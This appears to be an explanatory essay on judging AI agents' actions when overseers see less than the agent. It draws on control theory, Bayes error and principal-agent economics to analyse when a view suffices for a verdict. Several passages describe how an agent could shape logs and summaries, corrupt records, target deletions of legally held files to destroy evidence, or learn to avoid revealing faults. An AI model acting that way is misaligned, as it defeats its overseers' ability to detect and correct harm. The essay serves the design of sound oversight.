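# Judging an AI's actions without seeing what it saw

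## When the overseer sees less than the AI

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal given by a person, through actions such as opening files, reading web pages, running code and sending messages. Overseeing an agent means judging what it does, whether by approving an action in advance, grading the result or rewarding the agent during training. The overseer may be a person or another program, and usually sees only part of what the agent saw. For example, people who give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down do not see the web pages that the model read before answering, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Engineers use the term *partial observability* when someone sees only part of the relevant state of the world. Economists use the term *information asymmetry* when one party knows relevant facts that another does not.

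An overseer can judge an agent's actions reliably even when it sees less than the agent. A clerk can usually approve an expense claim for a dinner from the receipt, without having been there. Judgment fails when the right answer depends on a fact the overseer doesn't have. Whoever designs the task can often give the overseer that fact.

### Missing skill, missing time and missing observations

An overseer may misjudge an action because they lack skill, time or observations. The first two problems can arise in any kind of review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks the researchers supplied but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants had all the information they needed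 to find the defect, since they could read the code, reread the requirements and run their own tests. The instructions also warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. More skilled programmers did better. Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Spending more time probably helped too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of that gap may be time spent repairing the defect. Those who failed mostly did not know it. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or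 5 out of 5. Still, a good programmer given an afternoon could have caught these errors from the material on the screen.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a mathematical treatment of when a system may rely on a message, gives an example of a safeguard that lacks an observation it needs. A safeguard here is a program that allows or blocks an agent's steps. A woman named Oma is renewing her passport with an agent's help. Her form passes its checks, and the system records the success. Oma then edits the form, but nothing records the edit. The safeguard must now decide whether the agent may mark the application as ready. It should allow this only if Oma has left the form alone since the check, but the record is the same whether or not she has, so further computation over it cannot reveal the edit. The safeguard could decide correctly if it also observed whether anyone had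 edited the form since the check.

An overseer can misjudge a case because it lacks skill or time, or because it lacks observations. To tell which, we can ask whether an overseer with unlimited skill and time would always get the case right from the same material. If so, the real overseer lacked skill or time. If not, observations are missing, and the usual remedies of better training, more reviewers or a stronger model as judge will not supply them. An overseer who judges an AI's actions without seeing what the AI saw has this second problem.

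### When a view is sufficient

Call everything that the overseer gets to see about a case the *view*, and the overseer's judgment on the action the *verdict*. The verdict may be allow or block, correct or incorrect, better or worse. A view is *sufficient* when any two situations that look the same to the overseer call for the same verdict. In symbols, let v(s) be the view that situation s produces and d(s) the right verdict in it. The view is sufficient when

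v(s) = v(s′) implies d(s) = d(s′)

for all situations s and s′ that can occur.

If the condition fails, no overseer can always be right. Suppose that two situations look the same to the overseer, but one calls for "allow" and the other for "block". The overseer bases the verdict on the view alone, so the verdict is the same in both situations and wrong in one. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the general principle as "judgement is bounded by perception". Choosing at random does not help, because an overseer who allows with probability p on that view is right with probability p in the first situation and 1 − p in the second, and the two always add up to one.

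If the condition holds, it is possible for an overseer to always be right. All situations that look the same to the overseer have the same right verdict, so the overseer can look it up in a table with one line per view. For safeguards that work from limited observations, Alglave and Cousot prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. Knowing the table requires understanding the rules and which situations can arise, but this is knowledge about the task in general and can be in place before the agent starts.

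Whether a record is sufficient depends on the question. The passport record may be enough to judge whether the agent ran its checks in the right order, but not whether the form is still ready. Sufficiency also depends on which situations are compatible with what the overseer sees. If Oma could not have edited the form after the check, the old record would be enough to judge that the form is still ready. Alglave and Cousot prove that enlarging the set of possible situations can remove approvals that a safe overseer could have given, but cannot add any.

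An overseer needs more information to give a reason for a verdict than to reach the verdict. An overseer who sees only the note "not cleared for deletion" knows to block the deletion, but cannot tell whether a court order or a tax rule forbids it. In Alglave and Cousot's account, a safeguard may report a reason for rejecting a step only if that reason is true in every situation consistent with what the safeguard can see.

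Designers want the smallest set of observations that makes a view sufficient. When the situations can be listed, they can easily check a proposed set by confirming that every acceptable situation differs from every unacceptable one in at least one observation. Finding the smallest set, however, is hard. Alglave and Cousot show that deciding whether some set of at most k observations is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large instances.

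### The least possible error

Many views are not quite sufficient, and it is useful to know how much that costs. Take a view v, and let η(v) be the probability that "block" is the right verdict given that view. An overseer who allows is then wrong with probability η(v), and one who blocks is wrong with probability 1 − η(v). The best the overseer can do is choose the likelier verdict and accept the smaller of the two risks. Averaged over the views as they come up, this gives

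least possible error = E[min(η(v), 1 − η(v))],

that is, the average over views of the probability of the less likely verdict. Statisticians call the quantity the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, credit the formula to Cover (1968). No rule that uses the same observations can go below it. It is zero when the view is sufficient, and it reaches one half when every view leaves the two verdicts equally likely.

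To apply the formula, suppose a company has an agent delete old files from its storage, and an overseer must approve each deletion. Files more than seven years old may be deleted unless they are under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve documents that a lawsuit may require. The agent can see which files are on hold, but the overseer can see only each file's age. Every file the agent proposes to delete is more than seven years old, and 5% of files that old are on hold.

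The overseer then sees only "old" for every request, and the formula gives min(0.05, 0.95) = 0.05. The best rule is to approve every deletion, which is wrong 5% of the time. In 1,000 requests, this allows 50 deletions of files that the company had to keep. These are false negatives, harmful actions that the overseer allows. Blocking everything would produce 950 false positives, harmless actions that the overseer blocks. Blocking some requests at random is also worse than approving them all. For example, an overseer who blocks one request in ten at random is wrong 14% of the time (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%).

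An added observation lowers the overseer's error only if it changes the best verdict in some cases. Suppose the overseer learns each file's exact age. Half the files are between seven and ten years old, and 8% of those are on hold. The other half are older, and 2% of those are on hold. "Allow" is still more likely to be right in both groups, so the least possible error is again 5%, the average of 8% and 2%.

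If each request also states whether the file is on hold, the overseer's lowest possible error falls from 5% to zero, because "old and on hold" and "old and not on hold" each call for a single verdict. The overseer doesn't need to read the file, see the folder it came from or follow the agent's search through the storage system. An overseer who saw all of that but found no hint of the hold would still be wrong 5% of the time. The share of the agent's observations that reaches the overseer is therefore a poor measure of how good the oversight can be. The accuracy of the one missing fact matters much more. If the hold marker misses one held file in ten, five wrongful deletions get through in every 1,000 requests, an error of 0.5%.

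The formula weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a company might not. If deleting a held file is more than 19 times as bad as keeping a useless one, blocking every request becomes the better rule on the age-only view. Alglave and Cousot's safest guard would block every request regardless of the weights, because it approves only when every situation consistent with a view is acceptable. Changing the weights changes which mistakes the overseer makes, but the overseer still can't tell the 50 held files from the 950 others.

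### Agents at work over material nobody reads

Autonomous agents have made it common for an overseer to see less than the AI. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes these agents moving into daily deployment during 2026, and lists deleted files among the harms that follow when an agent's actions drift from its user's goal. Passi and Singh argue that a user who hands over a goal also hands over discretion about how to reach it. In their account, effective oversight requires sufficient observation of the system's actions, as well as knowledge of the system, control over it and timely intervention. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, even a team whose job is to test agents does not watch them continuously. The team runs them under set conditions and examines the outputs, traces and logs afterwards.

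Scale makes closer watching unlikely. Agents may pursue a goal for hours or days, and as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes, a supervisor who can follow one agent in detail cannot do so with hundreds. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One had asked an agent to build something, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, those who found monitoring more demanding tended to agree more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand, though heavy workloads or inexperience may explain this correlation. In 59% of the responses about granting agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

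Much of this is a lack of time rather than a lack of access, since the users could have opened the code. But when reviewers routinely lack the time to look at something, the effect is the same as if they couldn't see it. A log that nobody will open adds nothing to what they see. If a company's reviewers read one screen per request, the company would do well to treat that screen as all they see and ask whether it is enough to judge the AI's actions.

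### Three traditions

Computer scientists have studied *verification asymmetry*, the property of tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Someone checking a finished grid needs only the grid and the rules, not the solver's trial and error. Preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher has an answer key or a programmer has good test cases. Other tasks lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and testing a new diet takes years even though someone can propose it in a sentence. Wei writes about effort, but the sudoku and the diet also differ in what the checker can see. The finished grid contains everything that bears on its correctness, but someone checking a diet has to look beyond the proposal to learn how it affects people's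 health.

Control theorists study what a controller can achieve with the sensors it has. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) belongs to a branch of the field in which a supervisor switches some of a machine's possible events on or off but sees only some of the events that occur. Two histories are "lookalike" when the supervisor observes the same sequence of events in both. *Observability* requires, roughly, that a next step which is acceptable after one history is never unacceptable after its lookalike. A supervisor that keeps the machine to the desired behaviour without getting stuck exists if and only if that behaviour satisfies both observability and controllability, a condition on the events that the supervisor cannot prevent. Alglave and Cousot present their condition as the counterpart of observability. Control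 engineers also habitually work out which measurements a given decision needs before they run the system.

Research on delegated work in organizations considers the interests of the people being judged. Managers and clients have always had to assess work they did not watch, often by its results. Workers who know what the manager checks can focus on that and neglect the rest.

Cases of limited sight therefore differ in who or what determines what the overseer sees. In a sensor network, the only question is where to put the sensors, because nobody is trying to mislead anyone. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses a game in which a human and an AI share a goal, but only the AI knows the quality of the action it proposes and only the human knows what she values. Misjudgments can arise there without any conflict of interest. In the most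 extreme cases, the agent shapes what the overseer sees, because it writes the log, drafts the summary or chooses which facts to report. A reassuring view could then come from any situation that the agent can make look reassuring, so a view that would be sufficient without an adversary may not be sufficient with one. In the file-deletion case, a hold marker copied from a register that the agent cannot edit would still settle the matter, but a marker that the agent fills in would settle it only if the agent fills it in truthfully.

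## Inferring one quantity from a few sensors

Operators of a chemical plant or a power grid measure only a small part of what goes on inside it. Engineers call a system's relevant quantities at one moment its *state*, and since the 1960s control theory has included tests of what a given set of sensors reveals about the state. A system is *observable* if someone who knows how it works can compute the whole state from measurements recorded over a period of time. An overseer rarely needs the whole state. More recently, researchers have studied when the sensors are enough to determine one chosen quantity, even if the rest of the state stays hidden.

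### A measurement and its rates of change

The theory is simplest for linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables and the inputs:

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx.

Here x lists the n state variables, x′ their rates of change, u the inputs (heater settings, for example), and y the measurements. The matrix A describes how the variables influence one another, B how the inputs influence them, and C what the sensors pick up. The engineer knows everything except x, and can calculate the effect of the known inputs and subtract it, so we can leave u out.

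The sensors give Cx directly. They also show how fast the readings change, which is y′ = Cx′ = CAx, and how fast that rate itself changes, which is CA²x. Stacking these rows on top of one another gives the observability matrix

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹].

The engineer can therefore compute Ox from the measurements. This determines the whole state if and only if O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent (Kálmán's rank condition). Further derivatives add no information, because Aⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A.

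Suppose three tanks contain dye. Tank 2 drains into tank 1, while tanks 1 and 3 drain into a sewer. The amounts of dye follow

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂
x₂′ = −x₂
x₃′ = −x₃

and the only sensor measures x₁. The observability matrix has the rows

(1, 0, 0)
(−1, 1, 0)
(1, −2, 0).

The third row equals minus the first row minus twice the second, so the rank is 2 and the sensor readings don't determine the full state. But the first two rows add up to (0, 1, 0), so x₂ = y + y′. If tank 1 holds 2 grams of dye and is gaining 1 gram a minute, tank 2 must hold 3 grams. Tank 3's column contains only zeros, so the sensor would give the same readings whether that tank held no dye or a kilogram of it.

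### Recovering only the quantity that matters

*Functional observability* is the property that tank 2 has and tank 3 lacks. Write the quantity of interest as z = Fx, where F is a row of weights, such as (0, 1, 0) for tank 2. The system is functionally observable for that target if measurements over some finite time determine z, whatever the starting state. As Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, prove, this holds exactly when F lies in the row space of O, the set of all weighted sums of O's rows. To check it, append F to the matrix and see whether the rank rises:

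rank [O; F] = rank O.

In the dye example, appending (0, 1, 0) leaves the rank at 2, but appending (0, 0, 1) raises it to 3, so the amount of dye in tank 3 fails the test. The total amount of dye, with weights (1, 1, 1), also fails, as does any other target that gives weight to tank 3.

The measurements determine z only if any two states that produce the same measurements also have the same z. This is the condition for a sufficient view, with a number in place of a verdict. Lang and colleagues use a related condition to work out what a learner can recover from human feedback.

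If a linear system fails the test, some change to the state alters z without altering any measurement. That change can be scaled to shift z by any amount while the measurements stay the same. Unless the engineer knows some limits on the state, z could therefore be any number, and an overseer could not tell whether it exceeds a safety threshold. Known limits, such as a tank's capacity or the fact that an amount of dye is never negative, can narrow the range.

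*Functional Observability, Structural Functional Observability and Optimal Sensor Placement* (Zhang, Fernando and Darouach, 2023) lists five earlier papers that replaced the rank test with one based on the eigenvalues of A, as if it worked for every linear system. The eigenvalue test fails for a vehicle with constant acceleration and a sensor that measures only the acceleration. The vehicle's speed passes the eigenvalue test but fails the rank test, and the rank test is right because the acceleration reveals nothing about how fast the vehicle was going at the start. The eigenvalue test is reliable when A is diagonalizable, which roughly means that the system's motion splits into separate modes that each grow, shrink or oscillate on their own.

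An estimate can improve with time even when measurements don't help. Tank 3 drains by itself, so a guess that it is empty gets closer to the truth every minute. Control theorists call this weaker property *functional detectability*. It would not help an overseer who must decide now, and if the hidden quantity grew instead of draining, the guess would get steadily worse.

In practice, engineers avoid differentiating noisy readings by running a small program called an observer alongside the system. It simulates the relevant variables and uses the incoming measurements to correct its estimates. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten variables, two sensors and one target. A conventional observer has to track all eight unmeasured variables, while one built for the target alone tracks two quantities.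 With one of the sensors removed, the target can still be recovered, but the observer has to track seven quantities and relies more on inference from the model.

### Choosing sensors on a network

For a network with thousands of variables, computing ranks is slow and numerically unreliable. Montanari and colleagues use a map with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. They give two conditions for a target to be recoverable for almost all connection strengths. First, a path of arrows must lead from the target to a sensor. In the dye example, such a path leads from tank 2 to tank 1, but none leads out of tank 3. Second, the target must not belong to any minimal *dilation*. A dilation is a group of variables that directly influence fewer variables and sensors than the group has members, so their effects merge. It is minimal if no smaller group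 inside it is also a dilation.

Both conditions are necessary, but Zhang and colleagues found a network in which they are not sufficient. In it, a chain of influence runs from x₅ through x₄, x₃ and x₂ to x₁, the only variable with a sensor. A second chain, from x₇ through x₆, joins the first at x₂. The variables x₃ and x₆ form a dilation because both feed only x₂. The two conditions wrongly imply that x₄ and x₇ are recoverable. Both lie three steps from x₁, and the sensor picks up only a combination of the two. The more distant x₅ is recoverable because no other variable lies at the same distance. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if every variable influences its own rate of change, as in the dye tanks, a path to a sensor is enough to make a variable recoverable.

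Their analysis also shows that extra connections can do harm. If a sensor that reads only the target starts to pick up a second, unknown variable, its reading becomes a mixture and the target may no longer be recoverable. A broad report can therefore be less useful to an overseer than a narrow one if it merges the fact that matters with others. People can also use this result to keep a starting value private, because an eavesdropper cannot reconstruct a value that is not functionally observable.

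When a target needs only a path to some sensor, choosing the fewest sensors is a covering problem. Each possible sensor covers the targets that have a path to it, and the chosen sensors must together cover every target. The problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method that repeatedly adds the sensor covering the most remaining targets gets provably close to the best answer. Montanari and colleagues tried this method on metabolic networks, which map how chemicals in a cell turn into one another. Recovering the full state required measuring 8–16% of the chemicals. When the targets were a randomly chosen 1% of the chemicals, measuring 0.17–0.24% of all chemicals was enough.

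They also simulated an attack on a standard test model of a power grid with 118 buses (junctions where lines, generators and loads meet). Sensors at 18 buses report the phase of the alternating current. During a small disturbance, an attacker replaces one sensor's data with a copy of the signal at a neighbouring bus, so each false reading is plausible by itself. To catch this, 100 functional observers each estimate the true phase from a set of nine sensors, and a monitor compares the estimates with the reported value. After about 0.25 seconds, the mismatch was clearly larger than it would be without an attack. The observers rely on a model of the grid near its normal operating point, so engineers would have to redesign them if a large disturbance moved the grid far from that point.

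In a second simulation, a disease spreads between US cities by air travel. Testing is inadequate in 15 target cities, and the method selects 4 other cities in which to record deaths. An observer uses those records and the model to estimate the number of infected people in all 15, although the full state of the epidemic is not observable. Over 100 runs from arbitrary starting guesses, its predictions of when each city's epidemic would peak were much more consistent than those from the model alone. The model is nonlinear, so the guarantees about minimal sensor sets do not carry over. The simulation also takes the infection rates and passenger flows as known, whereas health officials early in a real epidemic would have to estimate them.

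### Deciding which events to forbid

Overseeing an agent usually means allowing or blocking particular steps, so the branch of control theory in which a supervisor allows or forbids events fits better. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* describes systems that change through abrupt events at irregular times, as computer operating systems do. The supervisor can forbid events but cannot force any to happen. Two 1988 papers, Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* and Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues' *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations*, study a supervisor that sees only some of the events.

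Two properties of an event matter here. The supervisor may or may not see it, and may or may not be able to prevent it. The desired behaviour is a set of acceptable histories, where a history is a sequence of events. It is *controllable* if an event that the supervisor cannot prevent never turns an acceptable history into an unacceptable one. Observability is the condition on lookalike histories introduced earlier. To state it exactly, let P(s) be what remains of history s after erasing the events that the supervisor does not see. The desired behaviour is *observable* if, for any acceptable histories s and s′ with P(s) = P(s′) and any event σ that can follow both,

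sσ is acceptable implies s′σ is acceptable.

Suppose workers at a dairy must rinse a tank before milk goes in. A worker either rinses the tank or skips the rinse, then presses a "ready" button, after which the tank can fill. The supervisor sees the button press and can block the filling, but does not see the rinse. It therefore can't distinguish "rinse, ready" from "skip, ready", and filling is acceptable only after the first. Allowing filling sometimes puts milk in a dirty tank, while blocking it leaves clean tanks empty. No supervisor, however much computing power it has, can allow filling for every rinsed tank and no unrinsed one. Either a flow meter on the rinse pipe or a button that works only after a rinse would solve the problem.

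Controllability, by contrast, fails when the supervisor cannot prevent an event that it needs to prevent. Suppose the supervisor sees the rinse but the filling valve sometimes opens by itself. The supervisor then knows that the tank is dirty but cannot keep the milk out, and fixing this would take a better valve rather than more information.

When the desired behaviour is not observable, a designer has to settle for part of it, and there may be no single best part. Suppose the dairy's supervisor can prevent workers from skipping the rinse but still cannot see whether they rinse. One safe policy prevents skipping and allows filling after the button press. Another lets workers skip the rinse but never allows filling. Allowing both skipping and filling would bring back the original problem. The theory provides no basis for choosing between the two policies, even though the dairy can never fill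 its tanks under the second.

Researchers have therefore looked for stricter conditions that guarantee a largest safe behaviour exists. One is *normality*, which requires every possible history that looks like an acceptable one to be acceptable itself. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) notes that relative observability, which Cai, Zhang and Wonham introduced, is weaker than normality but stronger than observability. In the dairy, both conditions lead to the policy that never fills the tanks, so guaranteeing a largest solution can rule out a lot of useful behaviour.

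Designers can at least check for this problem in advance. Lecture notes by Schmidt give an algorithm that tests observability in time proportional to the number of states in the plant model times the square of the number of states in the specification. The algorithm needs complete models of both the plant and the specification.

### Detecting a fault afterwards

An overseer who cannot block a bad step may still be able to discover it later. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath et al., 1995) defines this formally. A fault is an event the supervisor does not see, such as a skipped rinse. It is *diagnosable* if there is a number N such that, N events after the fault, every history consistent with the observations contains it. If a laboratory tests the milk after every tenth filling and always recognises milk from a dirty tank, the dairy will discover a skipped rinse within a bounded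 number of events, but there is no such bound if workers can postpone the test indefinitely.

Diagnosability is a weaker requirement than the observability a supervisor needs, because it allows the evidence to arrive after the harm. That may be good enough for a reversible action. A company that keeps deleted files for 30 days can restore a wrongly deleted one if its audit finds the mistake in that time. But even a short delay is too long when the action is sending an email with confidential data.

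Sampath and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the overseer has to detect a fault only if a particular revealing event follows it. A stuck valve, for example, can be detected only when someone tries to open it. This version is reasonable for machinery, which does not avoid being tested. In a history of the subject, Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis connect diagnosability to *opacity*, a property from computer security. A system is opaque if an outsider watching it can never be certain that a secret event has occurred. Security engineers want opacity to protect secrets such as passwords, but it would prevent an overseer from detecting faults.

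### Corrupted sensors

All of this assumes that the measurements are genuine. Suppose two thermometers in the same room show 20 and 35 degrees, and at most one thermometer is faulty. An overseer can tell that something is wrong but not which reading to believe. If a third thermometer shows 20, the overseer can conclude that the 35 is wrong. If two thermometers may be faulty, the overseer needs five, because two faulty ones that agree would outnumber the good one in a set of three and equal the number of good ones in a set of four.

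Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend this reasoning to linear systems that change over time. An attacker controls up to q sensors and can make them report any values. The engineer knows q but not which sensors the attacker controls. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the engineer can recover the state if and only if the system stays observable after the loss of any 2q sensors, meaning that, without an attack, every nonzero state would produce a nonzero reading on at least one of the remaining sensors at some time.

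The factor of two arises because an attacker can make two different states produce the same data. Suppose two states would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. If the first state is true, the attacker can falsify q of those readings to match the second. If the second is true, falsifying the other q to match the first produces exactly the same data. The engineer can therefore never tolerate corruption in half or more of the sensors. For almost all linear systems with p sensors, the limit is the largest whole number below p/2, which is two for five sensors and four for ten. Establishing the limit for a particular system is harder. In *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures*, Zhang, Xia and Liu (2018) prove that finding the smallest number of sensors whose loss destroys observability is NP-hard.

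The same argument works for a single target, except that only states in which the target is nonzero need to affect more than 2q sensors. In the dye example, three separate meters on tank 1 are enough to recover the amount in tank 2 without measuring tank 3, even if one of the meters is corrupted. An overseer who can get only a few independent records can therefore choose ones that help establish the fact on which the verdict depends.

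### What carries over to AI agents

Nobody can write down a matrix like A for most AI agents. An agent that reads web pages and edits documents does not follow linear equations, so the theorems about recovering z from y don't directly apply to it. The theory of supervisors is a closer fit. An agent's file edits, messages and commands are events that the software running the agent can block, while a colleague's edit to a shared file is an event that the software can't prevent and may not see. For a narrow task such as renewing a passport, a designer could list the events and check for two histories that look the same but call for different verdicts. Such a list would be very hard to complete for an agent that can write and run its own programs, and the guarantee doesn't cover events missing from the list.

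The linear theory also assumes that the engineer knows the inputs, but an agent's unrecorded actions are inputs the engineer doesn't know. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) covers functional observers for systems with unknown inputs, though it still assumes a known model of how the system responds.

When a complete model exists, the guarantee is stronger than an average error rate because it covers every history in the model, so an agent can't gain by deliberately picking the worst one. By contrast, in the earlier file-deletion case, an overseer who saw only each file's age and approved every request was wrong 5% of the time on average. An agent that wanted to destroy evidence could request only files under legal hold, and the same overseer would be wrong every time.

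The theorem on corrupted sensors is useful mainly as a warning about what counts as a separate sensor. Five progress reports from one agent share a single source, which is either sound or corrupt as a whole, so asking for ten would add no protection. A file server's log, a mail server's log and a register kept by the legal department are better candidates, if the agent can alter at most one of them and each is relevant to the question. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same throughout, arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. An agent that works for days and gains access to new systems could break that assumption.

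The theory does not cover the agent's reasons for acting. The number q is an input to the theorem, which does not explain why an agent would corrupt two records rather than four, or what would lead it to corrupt none. These models also do not describe an agent that learns from the overseer's verdicts. If training rewards approved actions, the agent may drift toward harmful actions that look acceptable, and may learn to avoid the events that would reveal a fault. Its behavior then depends on what the overseer rewards, and economists have studied this dependence in human workers.

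## Managers and clients who cannot watch the work

An employer sees what a salesperson sells but not how hard she tries. A bad month may mean that she stayed at home or that her largest customer went bankrupt. If her pay depends on sales, she loses income when she is unlucky, but if it doesn't, she has less reason to work hard. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. Unlike a sensor, she also knows what her employer looks at and can adjust her work accordingly.

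### Pay when effort is hidden

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) works out the best pay schedule for an employer who cannot see how much effort a worker makes. The worker chooses an effort a. Effort and luck produce a result x, which both the worker and the employer see, and f(x, a) is the probability density of each result for a given effort. The employer pays s(x). The worker gains utility U(s) from pay, which rises more slowly as pay increases because she dislikes risk, and loses utility V(a) from effort. The employer looks for the schedule that leaves the most profit, given that the worker must do at least as well as she would elsewhere and will choose whatever effort suits her best.

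For an employer who does not mind risk, the best schedule satisfies

1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a),

where fₐ is the rate at which the density changes as effort rises. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ is a positive number that reflects how costly it is to induce effort. Some results become more likely when the worker tries harder. For these, the ratio fₐ/f is positive and she earns more than the general level. For results that point to low effort, the ratio is negative and she earns less. Without the last term, pay would be the same for every result and the employer would bear all the luck.

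In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort equals the average time a machine runs before it breaks down again. The employer earns one unit for each unit of running time. The repairman's utility from a payment w is 2√w, and effort a reduces it by a². With λ, the weight on the repairman's utility, set at 1/2, an employer who could see effort would pay a flat 1/4 and require an effort of 1. An employer who sees only the running time x does best by paying (1/4 + x/2)². The repairman then gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for half a unit and 9/16 if it runs for a full unit. Under this contract he makes an effort of 1/2, half of what the employer would require if she could see it.

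The difficulty comes entirely from the worker's dislike of risk. A repairman who didn't mind risk could pay the employer a fixed fee and keep everything the machine earned, so he would have every reason to look after it. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring such a worker.

Now suppose the employer can observe something else, y, at no cost. Holmström proved that using y in the contract can make both parties better off exactly when y carries information about effort that x does not. Formally, y is uninformative if the joint density splits into two factors,

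f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a),

so that effort appears only in the factor that leaves out y. Someone who knows x then learns nothing more about effort from y. A coin toss is uninformative, and paying the worker by coin toss would only add risk. This result is the *informativeness principle*. Researchers have used it to ask whether chief executives' contracts leave out useful signals, as *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes.

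Holmström applies the principle to a machine that can also break down because of a part outside the repairman's control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more for the same running time when the failed part was not one he looks after. Holmström's formulas imply that the employer should then pay him as if the machine had run longer by the average lifetime of the parts he does look after.

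Weak evidence is worth more here than in the file-deletion case, where an overseer who could only allow or block gained nothing from knowing each file's exact age. An employer can adjust pay by small amounts, so even a faint sign of effort is worth something if it is free. Holmström adds that this may no longer hold if the contract must be simple, such as a fixed rate per unit. The principle also doesn't tell us how much a signal is worth. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that the gain from more precise signals can fall towards zero as the incentive problem becomes less severe.

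In this model, anyone who knows the pay schedule and the worker's preferences can calculate her effort in advance, so the employer does not use the signals to find out what she did. The signals matter because she expects them to affect her pay. Records can therefore lead her to try hard even if they could never show whether she did so on a particular day. Holmström also considers a worker who learns something about the task after accepting the terms and before choosing what to do, much as an AI agent reads a folder before acting on it. The principle still holds, except when a signal's effects across the worker's possible situations happen to cancel out exactly.

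### Judging results, behaviour or neither

Holmström assumes that the employer can measure a result. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, asked what managers do when they can't. He had spent two years with the parts distribution division of a large company. Its purchasing department, with a staff of 22, bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items had about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers.

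The purchasing staff could be so few because they did not need to know how a manufacturer made a part. They asked three or four suppliers for a price, considered each one's record and chose one. Their supervisor could check their decisions mainly by looking at cost. In the warehouse, no market set a price for fetching one box and packing another, so foremen watched people work, compared what they did with written rules and checked each person's output at the end of the day.

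In Ouchi's scheme, the way managers control work depends on how well they can measure the output and how well they understand the process that produces it. Managers of a tin can plant understand the process completely, so if every worker and machine follows the right steps, they know the cans are good without looking at them. The owner of a fashion boutique can't write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on leftover stock. The Apollo programme could have used either method, since engineers had specified every step and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. It monitored every step because a single failure would have been so serious.

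A corporate research laboratory can use neither method. Nobody knows which behaviour leads to a discovery, and decades may pass before anyone can tell what a discovery was worth. Ouchi argues that such organizations rely on shared values, which he calls *clan* control. They select people with long professional training and keep up rituals, such as seminars and journal articles, that reward the right attitudes. Ouchi (1980) adds that clans work well when members' goals differ little, even if their performance is hard to judge, while markets can handle conflicting goals if performance is easy to judge.

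Ouchi expects people to resent explicit monitoring and to respond by doing only what the rules require, so that they need still more supervision. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behaviour and measuring output were not substitutes for each other.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies in a similar way, by whether managers can observe their staff's daily work and whether they can observe its results.

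| | Managers can see the results | Managers cannot see the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot see the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a police patrol force |

A tax office can count both the returns its staff process and the money collected. Officers in a peacetime army can inspect drills and equipment, but without a battle they cannot tell whether any of it works. In war, commanders lose sight of what many soldiers are doing, but they soon learn whether a battle was won. Police sergeants cannot watch their patrol officers work, and cannot easily tell how much crime those officers prevented.

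Unlike Wilson, who asks whether managers can see the work, Ouchi asks whether they understand it. A boutique owner could watch a buyer choose dresses all day and still not know whether they would sell. Similarly, an overseer can judge an agent from a complete log of its commands only if the overseer knows which commands lead to a good result. Otherwise, a measure of the result would be more useful than a longer log.

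### Effort drifts towards what the employer measures

Most jobs include several tasks, and an employer can usually measure some better than others. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how this moved his work away from models focused narrowly on pay for performance. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), the central paper, opens with the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to raise her performance rating.

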